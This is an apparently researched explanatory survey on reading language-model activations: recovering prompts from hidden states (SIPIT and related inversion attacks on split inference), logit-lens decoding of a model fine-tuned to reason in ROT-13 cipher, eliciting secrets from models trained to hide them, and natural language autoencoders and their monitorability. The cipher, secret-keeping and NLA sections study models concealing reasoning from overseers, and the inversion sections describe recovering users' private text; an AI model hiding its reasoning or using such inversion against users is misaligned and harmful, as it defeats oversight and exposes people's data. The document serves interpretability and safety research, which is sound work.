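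Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same row in W_E. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and ordinary gradient descent, while real models run on rounded numbers and developers usually train them with optimisers such as Adam. We also can't infer from a zero probability of collision how far apart the activations are. Measurements on real models are therefore important.

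The researchers compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. They counted two activations as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. This gave about 343 billion pairs in Gemma 3 1B, again with no collisions. The nearest neighbours they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in the line breaks at the end.

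Rounding doesn't seem to cause collisions in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with weights rounded to 4 bits, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in Llama 3 and Qwen models after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

### Using similarity to choose what to test

Recovering a 20-token prompt on GPT-2 small by testing tokens in random order took an average of 3,890 seconds. SIPIT took 28 seconds because it uses similarity to decide which tokens to test first.

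SIPIT gives the model a free vector, which can have any values, in place of the next token's row in W_E. It calculates which small change to the vector would bring the resulting activation closer to the observed one, makes that change, and proposes the untested token whose row in W_E is now nearest to the vector. If that token fails the check, SIPIT adjusts the vector again. W_E is the right table to search because the free vector is an input to the model.

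The random and guided searches both recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. The guided search also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts on 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

SIPIT doesn't rely on the text being plausible. On GPT-2, it took an average of 107 seconds to recover prompts of 100 random tokens and 146 seconds to recover passages from the model's training data. An earlier attack, *Hidden No More*, also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but it used a language model to rank the candidates. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it also has to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token.

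SIPIT's running time rises only slightly from the first layer to the last. It can recover an input token even from layers where the earlier GPT-2 readouts ranked that token very low, because the activation still contains enough information to identify the token.

### Searching first and checking afterwards

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a version that keeps the search and the check apart. They worked with GPT-2 small's last-layer activations and recovered each token in four steps:

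1. Start with a free vector, such as all zeros, and run the model on the recovered prefix followed by this vector.
2. Adjust the vector repeatedly to reduce the mean squared difference between the resulting activation and the target. Stop when the difference falls below 0.0001 or the step limit runs out.
3. List the tokens whose rows in W_E are nearest to the final vector.
4. Run the model on each listed token in order and commit the first one that reproduces the target. If none does, commit the nearest token anyway.

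The table gives results for ten-token prompts from C4, a collection of web text. An exact match means that all ten tokens are correct.

| Maximum steps | Candidates | Prompts | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5 |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the longer candidate list, but the step limit also doubled. With the list kept at 2,000 candidates, a limit of 2,000 steps gave about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for around half the improvement. The longer list of 10,000 candidates is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the search often relied heavily on checking candidates to find the right word.

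They also compared both slower settings with SIPIT on the same 100 prompts and the same type of graphics processor. The 2,000-candidate version recovered 73% of the prompts at 17.8 seconds per token, and the 10,000-candidate version recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, because it tests real tokens throughout the search and stops as soon as one passes.

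At some positions, the free vector came close to reproducing the activation, but the program still committed the wrong token. The search can stop at an error of 0.0001, whereas correctly recovered prompts had total errors of around 10^−11. Similarity is therefore useful for proposing words, but a forward pass is needed to choose between them. With SIPIT, a poor similarity measure only slows the search, since every token is eventually tried. With a limited list, a poor measure can also make the search fail. Słowikowski and Majewski tried cosine, the dot product and the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, and chose the last because it kept the correct token closest to the top.

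The final check matters less when the search is easy. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, optimise free vectors for all positions at once by running them through the model, then take the nearest token to each vector without testing it. On Qwen3-8B, using activations from after the fifth layer, this method scored 99.65% on the average of precision and recall, and SIPIT scored 99.69%. Added noise lowered both to about 90.6%. The method was about six times as fast as SIPIT in this comparison, which used shortened prompts.

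Accuracy fell with depth when Fan and Wang made the task harder by setting half of the activation's entries to zero. On Qwen3-0.6B and a set of general questions, the share of original tokens recovered dropped from 98.9% after two layers to 69.8% after seven. Without a final check, the method also doesn't directly show which words are wrong. Running the model once on the whole recovered prompt would reveal the first mismatch with little extra computation.

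### How one wrong word spoils the rest

A wrong word affects every later position, because the model then processes the remaining candidates after the wrong prefix. Even the correct next word no longer reproduces the original activation, as in the last column of the three-word example. Exact recovery therefore requires every choice to be correct. A 66.9% success rate on ten-token prompts corresponds to about 96% at each position where the prefix is still correct. At that rate, the method would exactly recover only about 2% of 100-token prompts. In the 97.5% setting, it would recover about 78%. Both estimates are probably optimistic, since Słowikowski and Majewski found that later positions were harder.

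These failures are easy to detect without knowing the original text, and the signal is clearer than that of any token readout described so far. Słowikowski and Majewski kept a running total of the committed tokens' error across each prompt. For correctly recovered prompts, the total stayed near 10^−11. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong word and kept rising. By the end of the prompt, the two groups' totals differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

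The jump also suggests a remedy. When no listed candidate passes, the program can detect that its fallback choice is unreliable, so it could test the rest of the vocabulary before moving on, which is in effect what SIPIT does.

Most of the failures were common function words and punctuation, most often "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that these tokens lie in a crowded part of W_E, where a small error in the free vector can make a neighbour the nearest token. Names, technical terms and digits are farther from their neighbours and were almost always recovered. This is a privacy concern, because they are often the sensitive parts of a text.

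The failure counts may not show which tokens are hardest to recover. In 417 of the 542 errors, the correct token begins with a space, but so do most English words in GPT-2's vocabulary. Only about 149 of the 450 prompts failed, and each has one first error, so most of the 542 errors must have come after an earlier mistake. The list therefore mixes words that are hard to recover with words that happened to follow a failure.

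### When some of the activations are missing

SIPIT runs the model on each candidate, so it needs the model's weights up to the layer in question, as well as that layer's activations at every position. Researchers studying an open model have both, but they usually have the prompt too. The practical concern is privacy when a phone runs the first few layers and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest, because a server that has the weights can recover the user's text. Fan and Wang found that ordinary random noise strong enough to prevent this also ruined the model's answers.

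If we have only the last activation, the theorem still guarantees that exactly one prompt matches it, but we can no longer confirm one word at a time. We can test a complete guess with one run, but we can't tell from a mismatch which word is wrong. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to translate the last activation into inputs for a second language model, which then guesses the text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, the method recovered 48% of the tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 64% for Gemma 7B. On longer passages, it recovered a smaller share of the words but still captured much of the meaning. The second model can also fill gaps with plausible text, so a fluent reconstruction doesn't prove that its words were in the original passage.

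Recovering the input from the model's output is even harder. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduced a search that uses the scores of all possible next tokens. On a 33-million-parameter model, it recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens, but only 3.6% when it had 25 tokens of output text instead of the scores. On GPT-2 small, it recovered 99.3% of three-token inputs and 0.2% of ten-token ones. SIPIT recovered every ten-token prompt in the comparison above, although those prompts came from real text. Skapars and colleagues also attribute the difference to SIPIT's use of activations at every position, which lets it recover one token at a time.

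### What the model makes of the input

Recovering the prompt shows that the activations contain enough information to identify it, but not that the model uses this information. In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was "dog" every time, yet no two of the last activations matched. In Llama 3.1 8B's last layer, any two were at least 6.2 apart.

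The theorem also applies before training, so the activations of a network with random weights identify the prompt even though the network has learned nothing about language. Recovering the prompt therefore can't be evidence that a model understands or reasons.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find something about the input, the activation still contains that information. This is true in principle, but only in a very weak sense of "contains". An activation that identifies the earlier prompt about the animal that spins webs also determines the word "spider", because anyone who recovered the prompt could work it out. This would be true even if the model had never learned what a spider is.

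SIPIT's check can't show whether the model represents "spider" as an intermediate step, because "spider" isn't one of the input tokens. Adding it to the prompt would only test whether it was the next word in the input. A looser check for descriptions of such steps is to measure how well another model can rebuild the activation from the description, but many different descriptions may pass.

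## Turning lists of decoded words into sentences with a second language model

When a model reasons for several hundred words, keeping only the top token at each position still leaves a long list that includes fragments and false matches. Researchers can give this list to a second language model to turn into ordinary sentences, which are much easier to follow. But the second model can build a plausible sentence around a few nouns using information from its training, so a fluent paragraph may contain facts that weren't decoded from the activations.

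### Reading a model that reasons in cipher

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried this on reasoning that people can't read directly. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reasoning model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet ("Albany" becomes "Nyonal"), and to give its final answer in plain English. Because the cipher is easy to undo, they had the true text to compare with what they decoded.

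The model had to answer 50 questions about the capital of the US state where a famous person was born or died. Each question described the person without giving a name. For example, when the question is about the birthplace of the first American woman in space, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can answer "Sacramento". It answered 72% of the questions correctly. Allowing for small spelling mistakes, it named the right person in its reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

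The decoding then took five steps:

1. Save the model's activations at every position while it reasons.
2. Apply the logit lens at one layer and keep the top token at each position. A word in cipher usually takes several tokens, so the same English word often appears several times in a row. Drop the repeats.
3. In the most successful version, also drop every token whose logit falls below a threshold.
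4. Give the list to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, describe it as a corrupted transcript, and ask for a legible version of the original paragraph.
5. Ask a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare this paragraph with the true reasoning and rate their similarity from 0 to 10.

Lists from layer 58 scored much higher than lists from layer 40. Averaging the logits over layers 54 to 62 hardly improved on layer 58 alone, but adding the threshold at layer 58 improved scores significantly. Fang and Marks included two baselines. One is the grader's score for transcripts from two randomly chosen questions, which shows how similar it rates unrelated reasoning. The other is its score for the raw cipher text, which shows how much of the cipher the grader can read without the lens.

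### What the lens found before the rewriting

The study's best evidence comes from before the second model is used. Fang and Marks measured the probability the lens gave to the English translation of each word in the cipher. This probability was low at layer 40 and peaked around layer 58 of the model's 80. It then fell, presumably because the last layers have to produce pieces of cipher instead of English words.

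For a question about the US president in 1905, the list from layer 40 contains "Roosevelt" and "New York", but also "Molly", bits of computer code and words in several other languages. It doesn't contain the answer, "Albany". At layer 60, "Albany" appears many times, and long stretches of the list are almost readable. With the threshold, layer 58 gives "next need find out where Roosevelt was born", where the model's reasoning has "Now, I need to find out where Theodore Roosevelt was born."

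Here the lens mostly recovers the text the model is about to write, in English instead of cipher. *interpreting GPT* had already found that GPT-2's middle layers often show the next token. The new finding is that the English word still appears there when the model is about to write in cipher. The study doesn't test whether the lens can find steps the model never writes down, because it scores everything against the written reasoning.

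The English words may also be easier to find in this model than in one that developed its own code. Fang and Marks point out that they used low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how much each weight matrix can change, and trained the model on ciphered versions of its own earlier responses. The easiest solution may have been to keep reasoning in English through the middle layers and add a translation step near the end. The training also left W_U unchanged, so the lens could still use the original model's token vectors. If a model developed its own code through reinforcement learning, its middle layers might be further from English, and the code might not map onto English word by word.

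A second experiment suggests that the middle layers did stay close to English. For each person or state, the researchers saved the activation at the end of the plain name, such as "Sally Ride", and subtracted activations for random words. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the activations during the ciphered reasoning. The similarity peaked where the reasoning was about that person or state, and the difference from a random control was largest around layer 20. This test doesn't depend on a rewriter, but it requires knowing which name to look for.

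Reasoning in cipher is rather artificial. Fang and Marks tried four open models and couldn't get any of them to reason legibly in ROT-13 by prompting alone, even on a question as simple as the capital of Hawaii. *All Code, No Thought* tested 28 ciphers on up to 10 models and found that accuracy on maths problems can drop significantly when models reason in cipher. Fang and Marks's study is therefore a useful test of the decoding method, but it provides little evidence about what a model would do if it began to hide its reasoning without being taught a code.

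### What the rewriter added

One question was about the US secretary of state in 2009. The model's reasoning names only Hillary Clinton, who served under Barack Obama. The layer-58 list contains both names, but also the fragment "Cond" four times. The rewriter expanded the fragment to Condoleezza Rice, "serving under President George W. Bush", but later in the same paragraph wrote that Clinton was the secretary of state.

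"Bush" isn't in the list, so the rewriter must have substituted it for "Obama", which the lens had found. "Cond" is harder to judge. Condoleezza Rice held the post until January 2009, so the model may have represented her as a possible answer before writing "Clinton", or "Cond" may be a false match. The grader can't distinguish these explanations because it compares the paragraph with what the model wrote, so it counts a real but unwritten alternative as a mistake.

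The Sally Ride paragraph has errors of a different kind. The model's reasoning mentions that she went into space in the 1980s, and the list contains "198" and "s". The rewriter wrote that she "was born in 1951", which is true but appears in neither the list nor the reasoning. It also wrote that she was born in Sacramento, but she was born in Los Angeles. And it left out the model's mention of astronauts from Texas and Florida, although both states were in the list. Checking the paragraph against an encyclopedia therefore wouldn't show which facts came from the activations.

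The threshold may make this problem worse even as it raises the score. For the Roosevelt question, the list from layer 60 without a threshold has "190" followed by "5", while the thresholded list from layer 58 has only "190". Removing doubtful tokens leaves the rewriter with less noise but more gaps to fill. If it correctly restores "1905", the grader will reward it, whether the missing digit came from the activations or from what the rewriter learned in training about when Roosevelt was president.

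The lists also give the rewriter a lot of help. They begin with the question, because the model starts its reasoning by restating it. The lists for Roosevelt, Clinton and Ride all end with a passage that matches nothing in the reasoning, such as "first American woman fly space Sally Ride was born Sacramento answer Sacramento", which is the only place in the Ride list where the name "Sally" appears. These passages probably come from the model's final answers, which were in plain English. If so, the rewriter had the question, the person and the answer without needing anything from the ciphered part, and could have written much of the reasoning in between by itself.

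### Controls for invented content

The table lists five ways to find out how much of a paragraph's score comes from decoding.

| Control | What a high score would mean | In the cipher study |
|---|---|---|
| Give the rewriter only the question | The rewriter can guess the reasoning | Not reported |
| Give it the question and the final answer | The steps in between are easy to fill in | Not reported |
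| Shuffle the words in the list | The rewriter supplies the order of the argument | Not reported |
| Use material from another question | The score mostly reflects stock phrases | Partly, with two random transcripts |
| Use the raw cipher text | The grader can read the cipher | Yes |

The comparison between random transcripts is useful because all 50 questions have nearly the same form. Most of the model's answers include phrases such as "let me break this down step by step", identify a person, find a state and double-check the capital. Two unrelated transcripts will therefore be quite similar, and a decoding method should score higher than that baseline. But a rewriter that guessed "Sally Ride" and "California" from the question would also score higher, without any information from the activations, and this could be detected only with the first two controls in the table.

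The model answered 14 of the 50 questions (28%) wrongly, and these mistakes offer another test. A rewriter that relies on its own knowledge should tend to correct them instead of transcribing them accurately. Fang and Marks don't give separate scores for these questions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites their study as showing that the logit lens can reconstruct hidden reasoning in a model trained to use a cipher. That fairly describes the word lists, but the study doesn't establish how much of the final paragraphs was reconstructed rather than guessed.

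Experiments with other methods suggest that guessing could explain much of their apparent success. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about subjects such as countries, athletes and companies. Given only the original text and the question, the model averaged 64% correct. A version trained to answer from another copy's activations also averaged 64%, so this test couldn't show that the activations contributed anything.

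They then trained the describing model, but not the model it was describing, on facts about invented people. If its answers had come only from information in the other model, it would have got none of these facts right. It got between 12% and 45% right, depending on the type of fact. The names in the input were apparently enough for it to answer from its own training.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used better controls on a simpler task. They trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, and gave a smaller model tokens from a middle-layer readout to help it guess the secret. In one control, the smaller model received only the conversation. Adding logit-lens tokens significantly raised its success rate in most settings.

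The other control used tokens from the same model before it had learned the secret. These tokens didn't help, and sometimes they misled the guesser. The one exception was a secret instruction written in Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. The comparison makes it likely that the useful words came from what the model had learned and that the guesser didn't invent them. A guess at one secret is also much easier to mark right or wrong than a whole paragraph.

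Training can make such secrets too easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models on little except the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it and made the readouts unrealistically good at revealing the secret word. In the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

### Assembling words by rule

A program with no knowledge of the world can replace the second language model. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) does this for small models that reason in a short series of vectors instead of written words. In one arithmetic problem, 3 crosswords take 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus take 5 minutes each. The top-ten lists for successive vectors contain 30, then 40, then 70, which are the results of the three steps in the correct order.

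A search program checked whether the lists contained every step of a known solution, with each step's input numbers appearing before its result. When it could also use numbers from the question, it found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. As a control, the program searched the same lists for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one of them 2% to 8% of the time.

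Without the numbers in the question, the success rate in three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because their readouts generally showed the results of steps but not the numbers used to compute them. So even a program with no outside knowledge can take much of its reconstruction from the prompt.

When the solution isn't known in advance, the program proposes steps that fit the lists and tests them by changing the question. For example, if the question has 4 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 in the readout should become 40. In the most readable model, the program found a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The paper calls this evidence correlational because it doesn't show that the model used the numbers to reach its answer.

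A similar test would work for the cipher study. One version of the prompt could say that an invented astronaut was born in Ohio, and another that she was born in Maine. The rewriter couldn't know where she was born, so the decoded paragraph should change from one state to the other only if the list contained that information. Researchers would have to leave the final answer out of the list, since it could also reveal the state.

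### Letting the model continue from its own activation

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) skipped the word list. They wanted to know how much information an activation contains about a paragraph the model hasn't written yet. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B and read the residual stream at the blank line between two paragraphs, which is a single token.

Their first method gives a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a start marker and a blank line. They replace the blank line's activations with those saved from the original text, then let the model write up to 128 tokens. If the new paragraph resembles the original, the information must have come through the transplanted activations, because the copy has no other access to the earlier text.

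Their second method trains a linear map from the activations to the vectors used by SONAR, a separate system that can turn a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and turn that vector back into text. As in the cipher study, a different model from the one being studied writes the text.

The baselines show how much a language model can do by guessing. In one, the model starts from the blank line with no transplanted activations. In others, it is also given the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. As an upper comparison, the model writes the paragraph again with the whole earlier text available. The table shows how similar the results were to the original paragraph. The first column is the cosine similarity between vectors representing the two texts, and the other two are based on ratings by GPT-4o mini.

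| Method | Similarity | Related subject or closer (%) | Shared details with supporting facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line only | 0.20 | 4 | – |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 17 |
| Transplanted activation | 0.43 | 43 | 15 |
| Trained map to SONAR | 0.55 | 76 | 3 |
| Whole earlier text | 0.82 | 99 | 79 |

Both methods did far better than the blank line, and roughly as well as revealing five tokens. The trained map was better at finding the subject, and beat even the ten-token baseline's 51%. The transplanted activation was less consistent, but recovered more detail when it worked.

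The two methods handled missing information differently in one example, where the original paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The model continuing from the transplanted activation wrote about a conference "held on [Date] at [Location]", with the brackets left in. The trained map described a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019, celebrating its 35th anniversary. It was right about poetry, which the other method missed, but made up the place and the dates. A reader without the original could not tell which details were correct.

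The comparison with five tokens is easy to overinterpret as evidence of planning. The model uses the activation at the blank line to predict the first token of the next paragraph, so some of the similarity may come from ordinary next-token prediction. Consecutive paragraphs of an article also usually share a subject, so a method that recovered only the current subject would score well without finding any plan for what comes next.

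Pochinkov and colleagues addressed the second problem with texts that change subject between paragraphs, this time using Gemma 2 9B. Text continued from the activations just before the blank line had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The average rose to 0.48 at the blank line and to 0.65 after it, when the model had begun writing the new paragraph. The activation at the blank line therefore carries information about the new subject, and most of that information seems to first appear there.

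The researchers also mixed activations from two runs, one where the model was about to discuss kidney disease and one where it was about to discuss monster trucks, to see which layers determined the topic. Layers 25 to 35 of the model's 42 had the largest effect. That is about the same relative depth as the layer where English was easiest to read in the cipher study, although the mixing test used only one pair of topics.

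## Checking a written description by rebuilding the activation from it

The cipher study did not compare the rewriter's finished paragraphs with the activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) includes this comparison in its training. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of a single activation. A second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector, and training rewards descriptions whose vectors are close to the original.

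In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude models. They note that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. Unlike the exact check on input words, both methods accept any text that produces a vector close enough to the original activation, so a description can pass without being true.

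### Training the two models

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for four or five snippets that describe a vector, with the rescaled activation in place of one token's embedding. It doesn't receive the text that produced the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and an affine map turns its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector, ĥ.

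A plain copy of the model writes nonsense at first because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. To give training a warm start, the researchers cut pieces of text short at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to write Claude's answer from the last activation of each piece, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the answer. Claude was given only the text, so its answers were guesses about what a model might be computing. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

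The main training uses reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished description. In the versions for open models, each step works as follows:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation h.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector ĥ, and the description earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², the negative squared distance between the two vectors.
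3. An update makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reduce its error on all of them.

In practice the researchers used the negative logarithm of the error, which ranks the descriptions in the same order. They also subtracted a penalty:

penalty = β × KL(current verbaliser ‖ verbaliser after the warm start)

This is the same divergence used to train the tuned lens, applied to the two verbalisers' word probabilities for the same activation. Its weight is β. It helps keep the text fluent by discouraging the verbaliser from drifting from its initial style. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Even with the warm start and this penalty, writing quality declined steadily during training.

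The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine), as *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) writes it. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than returning the mean activation every time. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

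A high cosine alone can be misleading. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.4. If the mean activation has length 0.6, always returning the mean gives an error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.375. If the activations are more alike and their mean has length 0.8, the mean's error is only 0.36 and the FVE is −0.11. The reconstruction is then worse than always returning the mean, even though its cosine is still 0.8.

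### What a good reconstruction proves

A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to get close to the activation, but a person reading the description may still learn nothing true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "reward" whenever the activation represented a penalty, and "penalty" whenever it represented a reward. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, the swap wouldn't lower the score, even though every such description would be the opposite of the truth. Any other reversible code they shared would score just as well.

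Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the criterion itself, because a sentence can identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

Chalnev's experiments on Qwen3-8B show how this can happen without any code. Out of 1,000 activations, the vector rebuilt from a description was closest to the right one 95.7% of the time. But for a word problem in which Alice gives away apples, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. It was still right that a female character gives away a number of objects, and that was apparently enough to identify the activation.

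Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the two abilities separately on one released NLA. Each description was scored by how close the reconstructor's vector for it came to the real activation. The correct description scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent descriptions with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a sample size of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points. That is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, which is weak evidence that the reconstructor can detect one false detail.

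The second result may make the check look slightly worse than it is. Denamganaï counted the verbaliser's own descriptions as true, but they contain mistakes. Some of the rival descriptions may have replaced one false claim with another, in which case neither version should have scored higher.

### Is the text a code?

Rewording tests check whether information is hidden in a description's exact wording. If the verbaliser and reconstructor used a code based on word choice or snippet order, changing these should ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French, and FVE dropped only slightly each time. Short summaries and rewrites that removed contradictions lowered FVE substantially, but they also removed information. In Denamganaï's test, a rewrite by an uninvolved model lowered reconstruction quality by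 2.1% of the gap between the original description and another activation's description.

These tests don't rule out the swap of "reward" and "penalty", though. A paraphrase would turn "penalty" into "punishment", and the reconstructor could still read it as a reward. The warm start is a better safeguard because it teaches both models the ordinary meanings first, and the training penalty then discourages departures from them.

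The strongest evidence against a swap comes from editing the descriptions. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They added the difference between the vectors to the activation. When they added it at high enough strength, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

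The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may have made that word more likely whatever the model had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. If "rewarded" and "penalised" had been swapped in the code, this edit should have favoured even numbers.

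Šekrst and Geld accept that the edit affected the choice, but question whether it changed a belief. The added vector contains the new claim, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The original activation could represent a belief, an instruction or just a tendency towards some outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in each case. The experiment is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the setup didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

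### Can the verbaliser guess instead of read?

The verbaliser never sees the prompt, so it can't copy from it. But an activation can contain enough information to identify the prompt, so the verbaliser might work out roughly what the text was and then describe what a model would probably think about it. The warm start trains it on descriptions Claude produced in much the same way. Li and colleagues had already found that a describing model can answer from its own knowledge.

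Guessing the text can't explain everything the verbaliser writes, however. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbaliser to three fine-tuned copies of the same model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each copy even though the user's message was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations.

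*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to name attributes such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English, giving it either the essay or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading the essay. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question. The descriptions therefore make some information easier to extract than the text does, although the verbaliser may have inferred part of the answer itself.

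### False statements in the descriptions

In the couplet example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives this as an example of an invented detail. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbaliser on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each verifiable claim against the text.

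False claims were common in the descriptions, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training while reconstruction improved a great deal. A better reconstruction score therefore doesn't require fewer false claims. The descriptions got general themes right more often than specific details, and most of the false details were related to the text. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

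The researchers also tried to find the errors by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy for this to be a reliable test of a single claim.

Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. However, neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, so the verbaliser could repeat the same wrong guess. All these checks apply to claims about the input. The researchers had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking, which is what an NLA is most useful for.

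### A test on competition mathematics

A forum post from June 2026, *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether open NLAs reveal the steps a model takes before it answers. It used about 900 easy competition problems from the US and Hungary. The models had to answer without writing any working. Each prompt included ten solved examples and repeated the problem five times, which helped the models slightly.

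The test used verbalisers for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to read the last activation before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description five times, and the median was the final grade. The table shows the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of them. Qwen's descriptions were much worse.

| Content of the description | Gemma, right (%) | Gemma, wrong (%) | Llama, right (%) | Llama, wrong (%) |
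|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84 | 47 | 78 | 38 |
| Singles out that answer | 42 | 0 | 44 | 10 |
| At least hints at how the model got there | 76 | 14 | 60 | 21 |
| Resembles a chain of reasoning | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with wrong candidates such as 1.5. More often, a description listed several possible answers and named a general method.

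If the verbaliser were guessing, we would expect this large gap between right and wrong answers, since it is easier to invent a route to a correct answer than to a mistake. In another part of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten did equally well. We therefore can't use the reconstruction score to show that the hints of reasoning came from the model's computation.

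The models' activations may also have contained little reasoning to describe. In a tentative test, linear classifiers predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80% of the time from the last layer. From the layer the verbaliser reads, they did no better than always guessing "1", so Gemma may often not have reached an answer by that layer.

Editing descriptions gave little support either. For 65 problems where Gemma's description suggested a mistake or an irrelevant idea, editing this out and adding the difference vector to the activation corrected the answer 11 times. Adding a vector from another problem, chosen at random, corrected it 10 times. Disturbing the activation was often sufficient to change the answer, so a successful edit counts as evidence only if unrelated edits correct clearly fewer answers.

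The reconstructions were poor. For Qwen, the mean activation over the problems was closer to the real activations than the NLA's reconstructions. When only the price in a problem about cans of soup varied, the mean was closer than the reconstructions from any of the three NLAs. Gemma's reconstructions still reflected some of the differences between prices, while Qwen's reflected almost none.

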